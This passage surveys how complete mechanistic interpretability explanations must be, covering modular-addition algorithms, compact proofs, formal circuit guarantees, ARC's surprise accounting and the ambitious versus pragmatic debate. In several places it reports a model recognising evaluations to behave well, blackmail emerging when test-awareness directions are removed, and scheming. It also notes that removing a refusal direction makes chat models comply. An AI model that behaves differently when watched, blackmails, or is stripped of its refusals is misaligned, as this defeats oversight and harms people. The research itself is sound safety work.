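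### A network with two real mechanisms

Finding no difference between the frequency bands would mean little if the method could not detect different mechanisms, so Makou and colleagues ran a positive control, a test on a system where there is a difference to find. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, and the first token of each prompt determined which rule applied. Under one rule, the network had to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy the token after it. Under the other, it had to ignore the earlier text and answer from a table it had memorised in training.

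Seven networks learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers used ablation to check whether the rules relied on different parts of the network. In six of the seven, ablating the attention heads after the first layer disrupted copying but not the table, and ablating the MLPs in those layers did the reverse.

In these six networks, the search found clearly different circuits for different rules. These circuits had an overlap of only 0.21, and adding the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts.

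The control makes the result on word frequency much more convincing, but the two mechanisms were easy to tell apart because one used mainly attention and the other mainly MLPs. The method might have missed a subtler difference. It keeps or cuts each connection at all word positions at once, so it could miss two mechanisms that use the same connection at different positions. It also doesn't check what a connection carries, which can differ between prompts, as it does for the name mover in GPT-2 small.

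### Two ways to add on a clock

In the examples so far, several explanations fit a single network. Researchers have also found that two networks can do the same task perfectly with different algorithms. The best-known example is modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and reported that they had fully reverse engineered its algorithm. On a 12-hour clock, it would work like this:

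1. Turn each number into an angle. Each hour is 30°, so 8 becomes 240° and 6 becomes 180°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle.
2. Add the angles to get 420°, which is the same as 60°. The network does this by multiplying cosines and sines: cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = (−0.5 × −1) − (−0.87 × 0) = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60°.
3. Score each possible answer by how close its angle is to 60°. The answer 2 is at exactly 60°, so it wins.

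On a circle with 113 numbers, neighbouring answers get nearly the same score, so the network used five circles, each with the numbers in a different order, and added the scores. Only the right answer scored high on all five, which gave it the highest total.

Nanda and colleagues had unusually thorough evidence. A formula based on the five circles explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Ablating any one circle hurt performance, while ablating everything except the five circles reduced the loss by 70%. They also found broadly similar results in networks with other depths, moduli and amounts of training data.

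Later that year, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can add in another way. They called the first algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza. The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but then averages the two points. The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 210°. For every pair of numbers that adds up to 2, the midpoint lies on the same line through the centre, which runs from 30° to 210°. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint falls on.

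The Clock needs to multiply its inputs, which attention can do, while the Pizza needs only sums and absolute values, which an MLP can compute. Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose heads always attended equally to every position. Both added perfectly, but the standard transformer used the Clock and the other used the Pizza.

The algorithms differ in how confident they are about each sum. With one circle, these are the scores they give to the right answer:

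| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Angle between the two numbers | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 = 2 | 60° | 1 | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 = 2 | 120° | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 180° | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza fails on the last sum because 10 and 4 are on opposite sides of the circle. Their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every answer's line. A trained network avoids this failure by using several circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

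Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the networks apart. When they kept only one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for numbers separated by certain distances, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance. They also measured how much each logit changed when they slightly altered either number's representation. Averaging treats the two numbers alike, so the effects should match in the Pizza network. The similarity between the effects was 99% in the Pizza network and 33% in the Clock network.

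Explained variance also distinguished the two formulas. With one circle isolated, the Clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in the Pizza network's logits, and the Pizza formula about 99%. Someone who knew only the Clock might have accepted 75% as a reasonable approximation and dismissed the rest as noise, although it followed a simple pattern.

The Clock still explains Nanda and colleagues' network, but not every network adds this way. Zhong and colleagues moved networks from the Pizza to the Clock by gradually restoring normal attention, and some networks in between may combine the two. Many others probably use neither. Among transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34% of those with one layer and 6–12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles, by a strict criterion. Zhong and colleagues left the remaining networks for future work.

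### Shuffles instead of sums

Researchers then disagreed about a broader class of tasks, those involving groups. A group is, roughly, a set of operations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as doing a single operation in the set. The turns of a clock hand are one example, since a turn of eight hours followed by a turn of six leaves the hand where a turn of two would. The 120 possible shuffles of five cards are another, since doing any two in a row gives the same order as one of the 120.

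In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended the Clock to such tasks. They proposed that a network represents each operation as a matrix, a table of numbers, and combines two operations by multiplying their matrices. Adding angles is a special case because multiplying two rotation matrices adds their angles.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander and colleagues gave a different account of networks trained on shuffles of five or six cards, in which the network sorts the shuffles into sets called cosets. With five cards, for example, one coset contains the 24 shuffles that put a particular card on top. A neuron can respond identically to every shuffle in a coset, so the network can narrow down the answer by working out which cosets contain it. They supported this account with ablations and interchange interventions.

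*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found shortcomings in the coset account that hindered its use in proving how accurate a network is. It proposed a third account, which gave a useful guarantee for most of the trained networks. The coset account had passed causal tests, so those tests were not enough to determine which account was right.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looked for one abstract algorithm behind the different circuits. Whether the Clock and the Pizza are two algorithms depends partly on the level of description. Both place numbers on circles and give the highest score to the answer whose angle matches the sum. An explanation at that level covers both, but it cannot predict which sums will fail when only one circle remains.

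### Twenty million lobsters

Biologists met a similar problem in the pyloric rhythm, which lobsters share with crabs. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified version of the lobster's circuit, with three model neurons and seven synapses. They used five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, ranging from no connection to one strong enough to control the receiving neuron. The combinations made 20,250,000 circuits.

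About 20% produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared 15 features of each rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, every feature was within the normal range. Two of these circuits had nearly identical rhythms even though every neuron and synapse property the researchers compared differed at least threefold.

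Stricter criteria did not narrow the possibilities much. Prinz and colleagues chose three of the successful circuits and looked for others that matched them within 10% on all 15 features. They found between 207 and 633 matches for each, and in these groups most synapses still ranged from absent to very strong. But evidence that fits many circuits may still identify part of the circuit. Here the rhythm tightly constrained one synapse, which was weak in 99.9% of the successful circuits and is also weak in real animals.

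In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich re-examined the conclusion that real circuits vary this much and discussed whether a database of simulations is a suitable way to find out. The measurements in crabs have since supported the conclusion. Another modelling study, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, also built circuits with closely matched rhythms and found that seven of the circuits' 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of the allowed range.

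Prinz and colleagues suggested that more evidence could rule out some candidates. The real circuit has to keep working under many neuromodulators, and some of the simulated circuits would probably fail under them.

The ambiguity in the lobster case comes from looking only at the rhythm, since a physiologist could in principle measure the strength of each synapse. The Clock and Pizza networks are similar, because researchers identified the algorithm each one used by looking inside it. The XOR networks are more troubling, because Méloux and colleagues could see every weight and still had thousands of explanations that passed their tests.

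### One answer or a class of answers

People who require a unique explanation argue that an explanation is supposed to describe what the network does, and two incompatible descriptions cannot both be right. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards for them. One would require an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states, including those outside the circuit, and to give a causal reason for leaving anything out. Another would require it to pass several different kinds of test.

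Méloux and colleagues are not sure that any realistic standard would leave only one explanation. Classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions. On a more pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network, even if others do too. Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search partly by arguing that its explanations were still useful for prediction and control.

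For the copying task, a class of interchangeable circuits seems to be the better answer. Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches, or at least five for models with a billion or more parameters, and keeping the connections that most of the searches find. In their experiments, combining repeated searches raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

Two explanations are interchangeable only if they make the same predictions about everything researchers want to use them for. The Clock and the Pizza always give the right answer, so either one predicts the answers of an intact network. But someone who wants to predict what happens when a circle is ablated needs to know which one the network uses, because only the Pizza's errors will depend on the distance between the numbers. Before treating two circuits as equivalent, researchers should look for an input or an intervention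 on which they give different results, as Zhong and colleagues did.

Even if no such test exists, a single circuit from the class may still be incomplete. This happens when a search arbitrarily keeps only one of two connections that the model uses. A complete account would include both connections and the fact that either can perform the same function. Repeated searches can reveal many of these alternatives, but they require a lot of computation. Finding the 75 circuits for the copying task took about 736 hours of computing on graphics processors, in models far smaller than the ones most people use.

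## Proofs about circuits and their cost

Most of the tests so far use a sample of inputs, so they cannot rule out rare failures. A proof can cover every input in a stated set.

The simplest proof is to run the model on every input in the set, but this quickly becomes impossible as the set grows. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts. To prove anything about so many inputs, researchers have to reason about large groups of them at once, and an explanation of how the model works may show how to group them.

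### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 small transformers that output the largest of four numbers. Each transformer has one attention head and no MLP. The numbers run from 0 to 63, so there are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of these inputs.

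In this explanation, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets, relative to the others, by about 3.4. Given 50, 49, 10 and 3, the head therefore puts about 77% of its attention on 50 and nearly all the rest on 49, so 50 gets the highest logit.

Gross and colleagues turn this into a proof by writing a program that calculates a number from the model's weights, and proving that this number can never exceed the model's true accuracy. For any part of the model that the explanation doesn't cover, the program assumes the value that would lower accuracy the most. A wrong explanation therefore gives a low number, but the model's true accuracy is still at least that high.

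Researchers judge each proof by how close its guarantee comes to the true accuracy and how much computing it takes. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats these as measures of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity, and notes that they can apply to explanations found by any method.

One of the proofs shows that the model must be right about a sequence if it is right about certain simpler ones. For 50, 49, 10 and 3, it is enough to check sequences made from 50, 49 and 3 and sequences made from 50, 10 and 3. (The last number, 3, stays because the model gives its answer at that position.) The program then has to go through combinations of three numbers instead of four. Shorter proofs avoid even that by using more of the explanation:

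| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs consistently gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be stronger for models whose attention depended more purely on the size of the numbers, which is how attention should work according to the explanation.

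The guarantees weaken because worst-case errors accumulate. Suppose 100 leftover effects each raise or lower a logit by 1. If their signs are unrelated, the total is typically about 10, but unless a proof can rule out all 100 having the same sign, its error bound must be 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix in the attention calculation separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't accumulate in practice, which would be a serious obstacle in a network with many layers.

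A tight guarantee is evidence of completeness in one sense, because it means that nothing outside the explanation can greatly reduce the model's accuracy on any input in the set. The explanation could still omit parts that the model uses, such as a backup that only ever supports the right answer, without weakening the proof. This kind of proof also needs an exact definition of a right answer, which is easy to give for finding the largest number but not for most of what language models do.

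### What failed proofs revealed

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of 100 networks that combine shuffles of five cards. Proofs based on the coset explanation gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network. Proofs based on the paper's own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input, but gave a bound of 0% for most of the others.

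When the researchers inspected the networks with poor guarantees, they found that many did not work as the new account describes. Some, for example, were missing neurons that it requires. The failed proofs therefore exposed real gaps in the explanation, even though the networks gave the right answers.

A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the researchers may have made needlessly harsh assumptions when they translated the explanation into a proof. Interventions, on the other hand, can support an explanation that is wrong. The researchers repeated the interventions used as evidence for the coset account on a network for which that account cannot be right, and the results still supported it.

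Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the approach to MLPs. Earlier work on modular addition had described what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Yip and colleagues studied networks that add modulo 59 with the Pizza algorithm. They found that each neuron has its own angle φ, and that it contributes roughly this much to the logit of a possible answer:

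ReLU(cos(s + φ)) × cos(t + 2φ)

Here s is half the angle of the correct sum, t is the angle of the possible answer, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the neurons' angles are spread evenly around the circle, adding up their contributions approximates an integral, whose value is:

⅔ × cos(2s − t)

This is largest when t equals 2s, which is when the possible answer is the correct sum. The neurons in effect estimate the area under a curve, with each one supplying a rectangle.

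Yip and colleagues could bound the error of this estimate for all 3,481 pairs of numbers using only the neurons' weights and angles, without running the network on any of them. For the four circles in their main network, the bounds were between 48% and 70%, while the actual errors were only 3–5%. The bounds were loose because excess area in one place partly cancels missing area in the next, and the researchers did not know how to account for this efficiently.

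They also found that the Pizza was an incomplete description of these networks. The Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the main network's logits, while the Pizza formula explained only 86%. Most neurons also carry a weaker signal at twice their main frequency. This signal supports the right answer when the two numbers are on opposite sides of a circle, where the Pizza is weakest.

### Circuits with guarantees

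Compact proofs start from an explanation that someone has already found. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead build the guarantee into the search for a circuit. They offer two kinds:

- **Over inputs:** with everything outside the circuit fixed at values such as zero, the circuit's output stays within a set distance of the model's for every input in a small region around each chosen example.
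- **Over ablation values:** on the chosen examples, the circuit's output stays within that distance for all the ablation values that inputs from a given region could produce.

The second guarantee addresses a weakness of ordinary faithfulness scores, which can change a lot with the replacement value.

To check a guarantee, Hadad and colleagues join the model and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. They use a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no allowed input can make the two outputs differ by more than the limit. Verifiers can work with ranges instead of single inputs. For example, if a pixel's brightness is between 0.4 and 0.6 and its weight is 2, its contribution must be between 0.8 and 1.2. To find a circuit, they remove one part of the model at a time and restore it if the guarantee no longer holds.

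They tested this on small image classifiers of the kind used in verification competitions. The parts were neurons for the handwritten digits and filters, which detect a pattern anywhere in an image, for the rest. These are the results for the guarantee over inputs:

| Images | Parts in ordinary circuit | Ordinary circuits that passed | Parts in guaranteed circuit | Time to find guaranteed circuit |
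|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runways | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The ordinary search tested only sampled inputs and took less than a second. Most of its circuits failed somewhere in the region, although the guaranteed circuits were only slightly larger on average. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation met the guarantee over ablation values somewhat more often, but still only 33–63% of the time.

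These guarantees cover much less than a whole task, since each region contains only slight variations on an example. They would be harder to use on language models, which are far larger than the networks current verifiers can handle. Prompts also differ by whole words, so a small region around one prompt will usually contain no others.

Hadad and colleagues also distinguish several meanings of "minimal". A circuit is locally minimal if removing any single part breaks it, and globally minimal if no smaller circuit works. In their example, a network with inputs A and B combines the outputs of six parts with XOR to give B. Three of the parts output B, A and A, and they form a working circuit because the two As cancel. This circuit is locally minimal because removing any one of its parts breaks it. But removing both parts that output A leaves only the part that outputs B, and that part alone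 is the globally minimal circuit.

To look for globally minimal circuits, they first find blocking sets, which are sets of parts that no working circuit can entirely omit. Suppose the blocking sets are {P} and {Q, R}. Every working circuit then needs P and at least one of Q and R, so the smallest has two parts. (This reasoning requires a guarantee that adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it, and Hadad and colleagues prove that this holds under certain conditions.)

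A globally minimal circuit would omit Q or R even if the model uses both, whereas the blocking set {Q, R} shows that either part can perform the task without the other.

### Which questions are hard to answer

Verification is slow partly because the underlying questions are hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how hard various questions about circuits in MLPs are, treating each neuron as a separate part. In the table, "hard" means NP-hard or comparably difficult. In the worst case, the running time of every known algorithm for such a problem grows extremely fast as the network gets larger, and most computer scientists think that no algorithm can avoid this.

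| Question | For one input | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the model's output alone? | Hard | Harder still |
| Is there a small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output? | Hard | Hard |
| Is there a small set of neurons that shares a member with every sufficient circuit? | Hard | Hard |
| Does the output survive every ablation of up to a given number of neurons? | Hard | Hard |
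| How many sufficient circuits of at most a given size are there? | Hard | Hard |
| Which circuit is sufficient and contains at least one neuron it cannot lose? | Efficient | Unknown |

The hard questions remain hard for shallow networks, and at least the first three remain hard even when an approximate answer is acceptable. Adolfi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or get as close to the smallest as the researcher likes in percentage terms. They also rule out three kinds of algorithm that may occasionally fail. They leave open whether the fourth question can be approximated efficiently.

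The last question is easy because the empty circuit fails and the whole network works. If we add neurons one at a time in any fixed order, some neuron must turn a failing circuit into a working one. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a neuron among 1,000 in about ten tests. The resulting circuit may contain hundreds of neurons it does not need. Adolfi and colleagues call it quasi-minimal, and suggest that fast searches such as ACDC sometimes give good results because they are well suited to finding circuits of this kind, even though these searches are unlikely to solve the harder problems in general.

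The fourth question, about backups, becomes manageable if the researcher checks only a few suspected parts. Twenty parts have about a million subsets, which a computer can test one by one on a small model.

These worst-case results mean that some networks would defeat any efficient algorithm, but they don't show that GPT-2 small is one of them. Training might produce networks that are easier to search, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. Researchers can translate several of the one-input problems into standard logic puzzles, which existing software often solves quickly despite their worst-case difficulty. Hadad and colleagues used such software to find the smallest set of parts that includes at least one part from every blocking set.

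The difference between the two columns for the first question matters most for completeness. Checking a proposed circuit on one input takes a single run, but there is no similarly quick way to check it on all inputs. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this difficulty partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a dataset so often fail elsewhere.

### Counting the surprise that remains

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that a proof must allow for every way the parts could interact, including ways that have nothing to do with the behaviour. ARC would instead assume that parts are unrelated until someone points out a connection. For example, by treating the digits of π as random, we can estimate without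 any proof that a tenth of them are 0. Such an estimate can be wrong, and people should revise it when they find more structure. ARC reports that this approach came much closer than the proofs did to the true accuracy of the models that pick the largest number.

To judge an explanation, ARC adds up two kinds of surprise, measured in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

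One bit is the surprise of correctly guessing a coin toss. ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs, each true or false, that always outputs TRUE. There are 256 possible inputs, so with no explanation this is as surprising as 256 coins all landing heads:

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is usually TRUE | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
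| The last gate is an OR, and its two inputs are always opposites | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The third explanation uses 23 bits because it relies on 23 facts about the gates that could each have gone either way. Counting these bits prevents an explanation from scoring well just by listing every answer.

The method also has a stopping rule, which most measures of completeness lack. ARC considers a model fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model during training, though that number is hard to know in practice.

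ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) reports the method's progress on networks that find the second-largest number in a list. The smallest has 10 parameters and handles lists of two numbers. ARC explained this network's error rate of about 1 in 13,000 with a total surprise of about 40 bits, which plausibly meets the standard. ARC thinks it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters, but not one with 432.

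In the largest of the three, ARC worked out roughly what five of the 16 neurons compute, such as the largest number so far. The researchers extended the same idea to build a network by hand that was right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the original. But they could not use what they knew to calculate the original's accuracy, so they count their explanation as incomplete.

ARC now concentrates on what it considers an easier goal, estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as random sampling would with the same amount of computing. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that does better than sampling for MLPs with random weights. The method tracks a statistical summary of the activity from layer to layer. The paper's main theorem applies on average over the weights as the layers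 become very wide. Training adds structure that random weights lack, and an ARC researcher wrote in 2026 that the group did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to use it.

The LessWrong post *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that an explanation of limited size would have to cover any scheming by the model, even if the scheming contributes nothing to the model's performance, while leaving out countless other details that also contribute nothing. A researcher who had returned to ARC later commented that ARC had much clearer answers to most of the post's questions by 2026.

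In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

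## How complete an explanation must be for its purpose

ARC's standard for fully understanding a model is very high, and few uses of a circuit explanation require it. Philosophers of neuroscience have argued for about two decades over how much an explanation can leave out, and interpretability researchers are now having a similar argument.

### Sketches and complete mechanisms

*When mechanistic models explain* (Craver, 2006) discusses a model that predicts very well but, in Craver's view, doesn't explain. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that travels along a nerve fibre. The equations reproduce many electrical features of neurons in many species. They describe how the membrane's permeability, or how easily ions cross it, changes with voltage. They don't describe what causes that change, and Hodgkin and Huxley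 said that they had not explained it. Biologists later found that the permeability changes because protein channels open and close.

The right amount of detail in an explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Craver puts descriptions of mechanisms on a scale from mechanism sketches, which identify some parts and activities but have gaps, to ideally complete descriptions, which include everything relevant to every aspect of the phenomenon. Few explanations, if any, are ideally complete, and Craver thinks one that was would be too unwieldy for people to use.

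A visible gap, such as a question mark in a diagram, does little harm. Craver worries more about gaps hidden by "filler terms", words such as "encode", "process" and "inhibit" that name a role without saying what fills it. People who forget that these words are placeholders have only an illusion of understanding. In the IOI circuit, "S-inhibition heads" is a filler term, and it fitted equally well before and after researchers corrected their account of what those heads pass on.

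Craver also distinguishes how a mechanism could work from how it does work. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way. One way to tell the two apart is to check whether an explanation predicts the mechanism's by-products. When a nerve cell's sodium channels open, for instance, a very small charge moves across the membrane. This movement seems to play no part in the cell's signalling, but a correct account of the channel has to predict it. Researchers similarly used a by-product of the Pizza, its lower confidence about some sums, to distinguish it from the Clock.

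Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi (2025) ask for something similar in neural networks. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that the intermediate states it describes match the network's own. This definition is stricter than the faithfulness scores in earlier sections, which compare only outputs.

### More detail or the right detail

Critics took Craver's scale to mean that adding detail always improves an explanation. Their best counterexamples are computations that occur in many neural systems. Some cells in the visual cortex respond as if they divide their input by the activity of their neighbours, and so do some cells in the fruit fly's olfactory system. Different biological mechanisms can carry out this division, so describing the mechanism in one animal would add detail without explaining why the computation is so common.

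Levy and Bechtel argue in *Abstraction and the organization of mechanisms* that researchers can often explain how a pattern of connections behaves without considering what the connected parts are made of. Boone and Piccinini argue in *Mechanistic Abstraction* that even ideally complete explanations typically leave out some details.

Craver denies ever having held that more detail is always better (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*). In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver (2023) require only that an explanation of how something works reveal some of the mechanism. They use the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, to show that the relevant details depend on the question. If Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer and it pops, the law helps explain why. But if someone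 asks why gases expand when heated, the law only restates that fact mathematically, and an answer has to mention molecules.

The three-step IOI algorithm has the same limitation. It can explain why changing the giver from John to Mary changes the answer. It includes detecting that a name has occurred twice, but it doesn't explain how GPT-2 small does this.

Both sides therefore agree that only relevant details improve an explanation, but researchers often can't tell whether a detail is relevant until they have tested it. For example, they would not have guessed from the three steps that the word "and" mattered.

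*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) offers one way to find out how much detail an explanation needs. It adds simple biological constraints to artificial networks that have to solve a task. For example, firing rates cannot be negative, and energy and space are limited. Without these constraints, a network could spread the same information over its neurons in many equivalent ways. The constrained networks predict the responses of single neurons, and the paper concludes that surprisingly few details matter.

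### "Necessary and sufficient"

Many neuroscientists judge a circuit by a standard that sounds stricter. They call neurons necessary for a behaviour if silencing them stops it, and sufficient if activating them produces it. The removal test and the faithfulness test are rough equivalents for language models.

*Causal circuit explanations of behavior* (Gomez-Marin, 2017) argues that it is misleading to claim a circuit explains a behavior because stimulating the circuit produces that behavior. In the paper's example, stimulating a circuit makes a cat chase a mouse. This shows that the stimulation was enough to cause the chase, given everything else about the cat at that moment, but not how the cat's brain produces a chase without stimulation.

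The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay objects to the word "sufficient" in her Transmitter article *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*. A brainstem structure may be called "sufficient" for a mouse's cries, but the mouse also needs lungs and vocal cords. Deeper in the brain, the other conditions a behaviour needs are harder to list, because neuromodulators can change the response of every circuit between the stimulated neurons and the behaviour. A slightly different experiment could therefore lead to a different conclusion about sufficiency.

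Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, defend the phrase as shorthand for the results of two kinds of experiment. Biologists who call a gene sufficient for a process don't mean that it would work alone in a test tube. They accept that the phrase is ambiguous for groups of neurons, because silencing a group might have its effect through some of the neurons and activating it through others. They also note that a car won't run without fuel, yet a full tank doesn't make it go faster than a half-full one. Removing a part can therefore show that the system needs it without showing that the part controls anything.

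Anderson and Sternberg's best argument for tests of necessity and sufficiency is an example of research done without them. Researchers studying the body's daily clock spent years on genes and proteins that merely followed its rhythm, until genetic experiments identified a gene central to producing it. Anderson and Sternberg conclude that the tests are "a critical first step, not a solution".

That is a fair description of ablation in language models too. Ablation helps researchers find parts worth studying, but a circuit can pass both tests and still omit a part, as happened in the model that needs any two of three heads.

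### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, two posts took opposite positions on how much of a network researchers should try to understand. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now chooses tasks on current models that might help make much more capable AI safe, and judges its methods by how well they perform on those tasks.

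The team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders and measured its progress by their reconstruction error. In hindsight, the researchers could not say what a lower but still non-zero error allowed anyone to do. They learned more from trying to use the autoencoders, which were good at revealing unexpected things inside a model but often did worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew what to look for.

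Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release provide an example of useful partial understanding. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activity associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this without a detailed account of how the model recognises a test.

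Nanda had already given up on full understanding as a realistic aim, saying in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that the idea "hasn't really panned out" and that he saw no realistic way for interpretability to give robust guarantees. In an introduction to the interview, Rob Wiblin suggests a more modest aim of detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, with other safety methods filling the gaps.

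Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, argued the opposite a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, where each experiment gives a little information and the overall picture can be misleading. A proper debugger lets the programmer see many wrong assumptions at once. That matters most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as they might if a model were scheming, or hiding its real aims from its developers. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working, which is important because future models may be very different from current ones.

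Gao thinks researchers can measure progress towards full understanding even without an exact definition of it. Every existing method scores zero on their strictest tests, so they use weaker tests and gradually make them harder. Each head in the IOI circuit has 64 channels, whereas Gao and colleagues have since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons in total. They also replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over ordinary training text rather than over sentences like those in the task. This makes the test harder because these averages don't preserve the signals that all the task's sentences share.

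However, Gao and colleagues got these circuits by training new models to be easier to understand, so the circuits don't explain GPT-2 small. Gao expects that researchers could extend the approach to existing models.

One commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding is possible. The commenter argued that answering a question about a model with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer, which requires knowing all the detail. The commenter had once hoped that less rigorous arguments would be good enough, but thought that self-repair and attention heads that suppress the right answer made even those difficult.

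A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to the pragmatic approach, arguing that nobody can predict the uses of the most important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work in advance by its practical benefits. The Google DeepMind team calls ambitious work one bet among several and wants researchers to judge it by what it achieves on practical tasks.

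The Sonnet 4.5 example supports both positions. It shows that an incomplete explanation can be enough to correct a misleading test. However, removing several of the directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not produce the blackmail seen when others were removed. Someone who tried only one of those directions might have concluded that the model behaved just as well when it did not suspect a test. Even the direction that worked only partly solved the problem, so the full blackmail rate may be higher than 8%.

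### Three uses

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts. One division may be better for controlling a model's outputs, another for understanding how it generalises, and another for detecting deception. The amount of completeness that researchers need differs between these uses too:

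| Use | What the explanation must get right | What it can leave out | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit one behaviour | Where a change will work, and what else it will affect | How the signal arises | Make the edit, then test this behaviour and others |
| Predict behaviour on new inputs | What the parts compute, and for which inputs | Parts that make no difference on those inputs | Write down predictions before running the model |
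| Rule out a hidden mechanism | Everything that could produce the behaviour, on every input in scope | Only what provably cannot produce it | Plant known mechanisms and count how many the method misses |

**Editing** a model requires the least complete explanation. One published claim is that chat models refuse harmful requests through a single direction in their activations. If so, removing the direction should make a model comply, and it does. Researchers can make this edit without knowing which parts of the model produce the direction or respond to it.

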